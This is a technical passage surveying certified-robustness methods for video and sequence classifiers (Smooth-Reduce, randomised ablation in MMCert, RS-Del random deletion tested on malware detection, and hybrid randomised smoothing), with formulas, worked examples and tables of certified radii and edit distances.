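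In *Smooth-Reduce*, Joshi, Pham and colleagues (2022) applied Gaussian smoothing to a 3D ResNeXt-101, which is much larger than the networks VideoStar and similar verifiers can handle. The network was about 86% accurate on clean UCF101 videos. They retrained it on noisy clips, raising the noise in stages, and tested noise levels of σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

Ordinary smoothing adds noise to the video, splits it into chunks of 8 or 16 frames and averages the network's scores. Smooth-Reduce first cuts the video into overlapping sub-videos of 64 or 128 frames. It adds noise to each sub-video, classifies it, and takes the mean or maximum of the sub-videos' scores before counting a vote. Joshi and colleagues plot certified accuracy against radius but don't tabulate the values. In their plots, the mean and the maximum both beat ordinary smoothing, the mean by more, and longer chunks and sub-videos help.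 They describe the certified radii for video as still somewhat low.

They used 1,000 noisy copies for each certificate, compared with 100,000 for images, because they often ran out of memory. Even so, a 64-frame sub-video needs 4,000 runs of the network, 1,000 for each of its four 16-frame chunks. At σ = 1, the cap of 2.3σ limits the valid radius for any video to 2.3, or 0.28 per frame when spread evenly over 64 frames.

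The other obstacle was that adding noise to video often led to "catastrophic decreases in accuracy", as Joshi and colleagues report. They suspect this is partly because of how the network averages over frames. So the extra noise tolerance that redundant frames should provide did not appear, at least with this network and training method.

The Smooth-Reduce certificates also appear to contain an error. The formula for R assumes one sample of noise per vote, but the published algorithm draws new noise for every sub-video. If a frame appears in four sub-videos, the network gets four independent noisy versions of it. Averaging cancels much of the noise but not an attacker's change to the frame, which is the same in all four. For a linear classifier with four identical copies of the input, the algorithm would report twice the true safe distance.

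The error could be corrected by dividing the radius by √m, where m is the largest number of sub-videos that share a frame, or by adding the noise to the whole video once, before cutting it up. The error also affects the image results. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the mean version certified 76% of images at a radius of 0.75, compared with 39% for ordinary smoothing. It used 25 heavily overlapping crops per image, so much of that gain could come from the error. Joshi and colleagues did not run adaptive attacks, which might have exposed it.

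### A few frames changed in any way

Randomised ablation is designed for an attacker who can change only a limited number of frames, but can change each of those frames by any amount. For each vote, the system keeps a few frames at random and hides the rest.

Suppose it keeps four of 32 frames and the attacker has altered two. The share of selections that contain neither altered frame is

C(30,4)/C(32,4) = 27,405/35,960 ≈ 0.762,

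where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k frames from n. The network receives exactly the same frames in these selections as before the attack, so its votes stay the same. At most 23.8% of the votes can change. A label that starts with more than 73.8% of the votes therefore keeps more than half of them, even if the attacker has replaced both frames with scenes from another film.

The top label needs a smaller share of the vote if the other votes are split among several labels. If the top label has 60% and the runner-up has 10%, then after the attack the top label still has at least 36.2% and the runner-up has at most 33.8%.

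Keeping fewer frames gives a stronger guarantee but makes each vote harder to get right:

| Frames kept, of 32 | Vote needed if two frames are altered | Most altered frames a unanimous vote can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.3% | 15 |
| 2 | 62.3% | 9 |
| 4 | 73.8% | 4 |
| 8 | 94.4% | 2 |

In *MMCert*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) extended this idea to inputs that combine several kinds of data and tested it on videos with sound. The task was to recognise one of seven emotions in recordings of actors. For each vote, the system kept five of a recording's 108 image frames and 1,000 of its 79,380 short audio slices. Wang and colleagues trained the network on similarly thinned recordings because a network trained on complete ones does badly with so little input.

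When the attacker could alter eight image frames and eight audio slices, the method certified the correct emotion for more than 40% of the test recordings. Ordinary randomised ablation, which samples image frames and audio slices from a single pool, certified none.

That comparison is less informative than it looks, because Wang and colleagues used only 100 votes per recording. At this attack size, ordinary ablation couldn't have certified a recording even if all 100 votes agreed, though it could have with 1,000 unanimous votes. Their own method dropped to zero for the same reason when the attacker could alter ten image frames and ten audio slices, and 1,000 unanimous votes would have been enough there too.

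Deleted frames are easier to certify. With ten of each deleted, certified accuracy stayed above 60%, and with ten of each added it stayed above 40%. In the 32-frame example, every selection from the 30 frames left after two deletions was already possible before the attack, so the attacker can remove up to 23.8% of the original votes but can't create new ones. A 62% vote is therefore enough.

The deletion certificate depends on how the network receives the frames. The proof by Wang and colleagues compares selections of frames and ignores their positions. This is valid if the network receives only the kept frames, in their original order. If the system blanks out the other frames and leaves the kept ones in place, deleting the first frame of the video moves all the rest to new positions, and the proof no longer applies.

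If the network receives only the frames kept by sampling, the method can also handle dropped frames when later frames move up to fill the gap and a new frame is added at the end. The proof can count each dropped frame and its replacement as one altered frame, whatever the replacement shows. An ℓ2 certificate would have to cover the change that the shift causes at every later position.

### Checking every possible loss

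If only a few frames can be dropped, the system can test every case, and the proof has no chance of statistical error. At 100 clips per second, testing all C(16,2) = 120 ways to drop two frames from 16 takes about a second. Dropping eight frames from 64 gives about 4.4 billion cases, which would take about 17 months to test.

Such a proof holds only for one rule for replacing dropped frames, and only if the remaining frames are unchanged. It fails if an attacker can choose the replacement frames, because there are far too many possible images to test.

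### Deleting frames at random

RS-Del, the method of Huang and colleagues, produces each vote by deleting every element of the sequence independently with probability p and classifying what is left. Although the random changes are all deletions, the certificate covers deletions, insertions and substitutions, without listing the possible edits.

Suppose an attacker replaces r frames. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all r of them, and what is left is the same as it would have been without the attack. At most a share 1 − pʳ of the votes can change. If the correct label had a share μ before the attack, it keeps at least

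μ − 1 + pʳ.

The prediction is safe as long as this is at least ν, the share needed to win, which is normally one half. Solving for r gives the certified edit distance

r = ⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With μ = 0.9, ν = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this is log 0.6/log 0.9 = 4.8, so the label survives any four edits. Huang and colleagues prove that replacing frames is the worst case, so the same number holds for any mixture of the three kinds.

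The certificate is much larger if the attacker can only delete. Randomly thinning the shortened video gives the same results as thinning the original in those cases where the random deletion happens to remove the same r frames. Those cases have probability pʳ, and wrong votes make up at most 1 − μ of all the votes. The share of wrong votes after the attack is therefore at most (1 − μ)/pʳ, which gives

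r = ⌊log((1 − μ)/(1 − ν)) / log p⌋.

With the same numbers, this is log 0.2/log 0.9 = 15.3, so the label survives any 15 deletions. (Huang and colleagues list this formula under insertions, because they count the edits that turn the attacked sequence back into the original.)

### Results on malware

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on a network that reads Windows program files byte by byte and labels them harmless or malicious. The table shows their results on the Sleipnir2 dataset, which they used for most of their experiments.

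| Share of bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median certified edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | no certificate |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

The network loses hardly any accuracy when 99.5% of the file is missing. At that setting, its answer was correct and certified against any 128 edits for 91% of the files. Testing every possible file within 128 edits of the original would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs of the network, while RS-Del needs a few thousand.

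Accuracy fell more on a second dataset, VTFeed, where deleting 99% of the bytes lowered it from 98.9% to 86.9%. The median certificate was the same, at 68 bytes.

Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than log 0.5/log p edits, which is 68 at p = 0.99 and 138 at p = 0.995. The medians in the table are at or very near these limits, so the votes were almost unanimous. With the same winning threshold, only a higher deletion rate could have made the certificates much larger. Lowering the threshold for the "malicious" label raised its median certificate to as much as 582 bytes. A lower threshold is reasonable for malware because attackers rarely want a harmless file to look dangerous.

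A certified distance of 137 bytes was typically only 0.06% of the file, and some real attacks change far more. Huang and colleagues also ran six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits. Four of them succeeded least often against RS-Del, which suggests that it helps beyond the certified distance, though without a guarantee.

### What random deletion would need for video

A video has far fewer frames than a program has bytes. The table applies the two formulas to a ten-second video of 250 frames, assuming the correct label always gets 90% of the votes.

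| Chance of deleting each frame | Frames left on average | Any edits certified | Deletions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 | 4 | 15 |
| 0.95 | 12.5 | 9 | 31 |
| 0.99 | 2.5 | 50 | 160 |

The last row is optimistic, because a network is unlikely to win 90% of the votes with only two or three frames, and in 8% of the votes it would get none. For a 16-frame clip, even p = 0.9 would leave an average of only 1.6 frames, so deleting frames from the whole video makes more sense than deleting them from an already sampled clip.

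The classifier must accept any number of remaining frames. A recurrent or frame-averaging network can do this directly. For a network with a fixed clip length, a rule could first pick 16 evenly spaced frames from those that remain, repeating some if there are too few. The proof holds for any classifier, so this rule can count as part of the network. The proof would then also cover an attacker who deletes one early frame to shift all the later sampling positions.

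The classifier must also work well on a few irregularly spaced frames, which would probably require training on thinned videos, as Huang and colleagues did with thinned program files. Kinetics looks like a promising place to start, since several networks still recognised most of the videos they had classified correctly when shown only one repeated frame. Something-Something v2 would be harder. Random deletion keeps the frames in order, but it makes steady movement look jerky and can remove the moment that distinguishes two actions.

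Lost frames often come in runs, and a variant of the method could help with these. Huang and colleagues allow the elements to be chunks, such as whole machine instructions instead of bytes. In video, a chunk could be a keyframe together with the frames that depend on it, so damage to any number of frames in that group would count as one edit. But the video would then have fewer elements to delete, so the copies used in each vote would vary less.

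Neither version helps much against a faint perturbation of the whole video, because that counts as 250 edits. Even recompressing the file could exceed the certified distance.

### Dropped and perturbed frames together

When few frames are dropped, a system can combine enumeration with Gaussian smoothing. It computes a radius for each of the 120 ways to drop two frames from 16, and the smallest radius holds for any two drops combined with a pixel change up to that size. With 1,000 noisy copies per case, this takes 120,000 runs, or 20 minutes at 100 clips per second. The system must divide the permitted chance of error among the 120 cases. If the refill rule repeats frames, the radius must shrink, because one perturbed frame may appear several times.

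Random deletion can be combined with Gaussian noise in a similar way. For each vote, the system adds noise to every frame and then deletes frames at random. The RS-Del formula gives the smallest vote that can remain after the attacker's edits, and the Gaussian formula turns that vote into a radius. This works because both proofs allow the classifier itself to be random. With a clean vote of 90%, p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the results are:

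| Attacker's edits | Smallest remaining vote | ℓ2 change also covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.64 |
| 4 frames deleted | 84.8% | 0.51 |
| 10 frames deleted | 71.3% | 0.28 |
| 15 frames deleted | 51.4% | 0.02 |
| Any 4 edits | 55.6% | 0.07 |

This calculation shows that separate certificates can't simply be added together. The system could certify 15 deletions alone or a pixel change of 0.64 alone, but with 15 deletions it can certify almost no pixel change. The calculation is based on the two published proofs, and it doesn't show whether a real video network could win 90% of the votes under both kinds of damage.

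Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, prove this point in general and derive a tighter joint certificate. Their method covers inputs with a discrete part, such as text, and a continuous part, such as an image. It makes random edits to the text and adds Gaussian noise to the image. Each random sample then has a ratio

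γ = γ₁ × γ₂,

where γ₁ is how much more likely the attack makes that version of the text, and γ₂ is the same for the image. The least favourable classifier gives the right label only when γ is below some threshold t, so its correct votes are those that the attack makes relatively rare. The clean vote determines t, and t determines the smallest vote that can remain. Calculating the two bounds one after the other, as in the table, is safe but may be too cautious, because the worst classifier for the first step need not be the worst for the second.

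The joint formula doesn't apply directly to dropped frames because it assumes that the continuous part always has the same number of values and that the attacker edits the discrete part separately. Deleting a frame changes which frames are present and removes about 150,000 pixel values at the same time.

Delattre and colleagues tested their method on a table of mixed data and on memes whose text and picture are harmless separately but hateful together. When they also tried keeping random pieces of the text and picture, much as MMCert does, they could certify none of the memes, whatever share they kept, because the filter rarely recognised a hateful meme from the pieces. Video actions that depend on a combination of frames could cause the same problem. If a label requires both the frame where a hand picks up a cup and the frame where it puts the cup down, a random selection of four out of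 32 frames includes both only 1.2% of the time.
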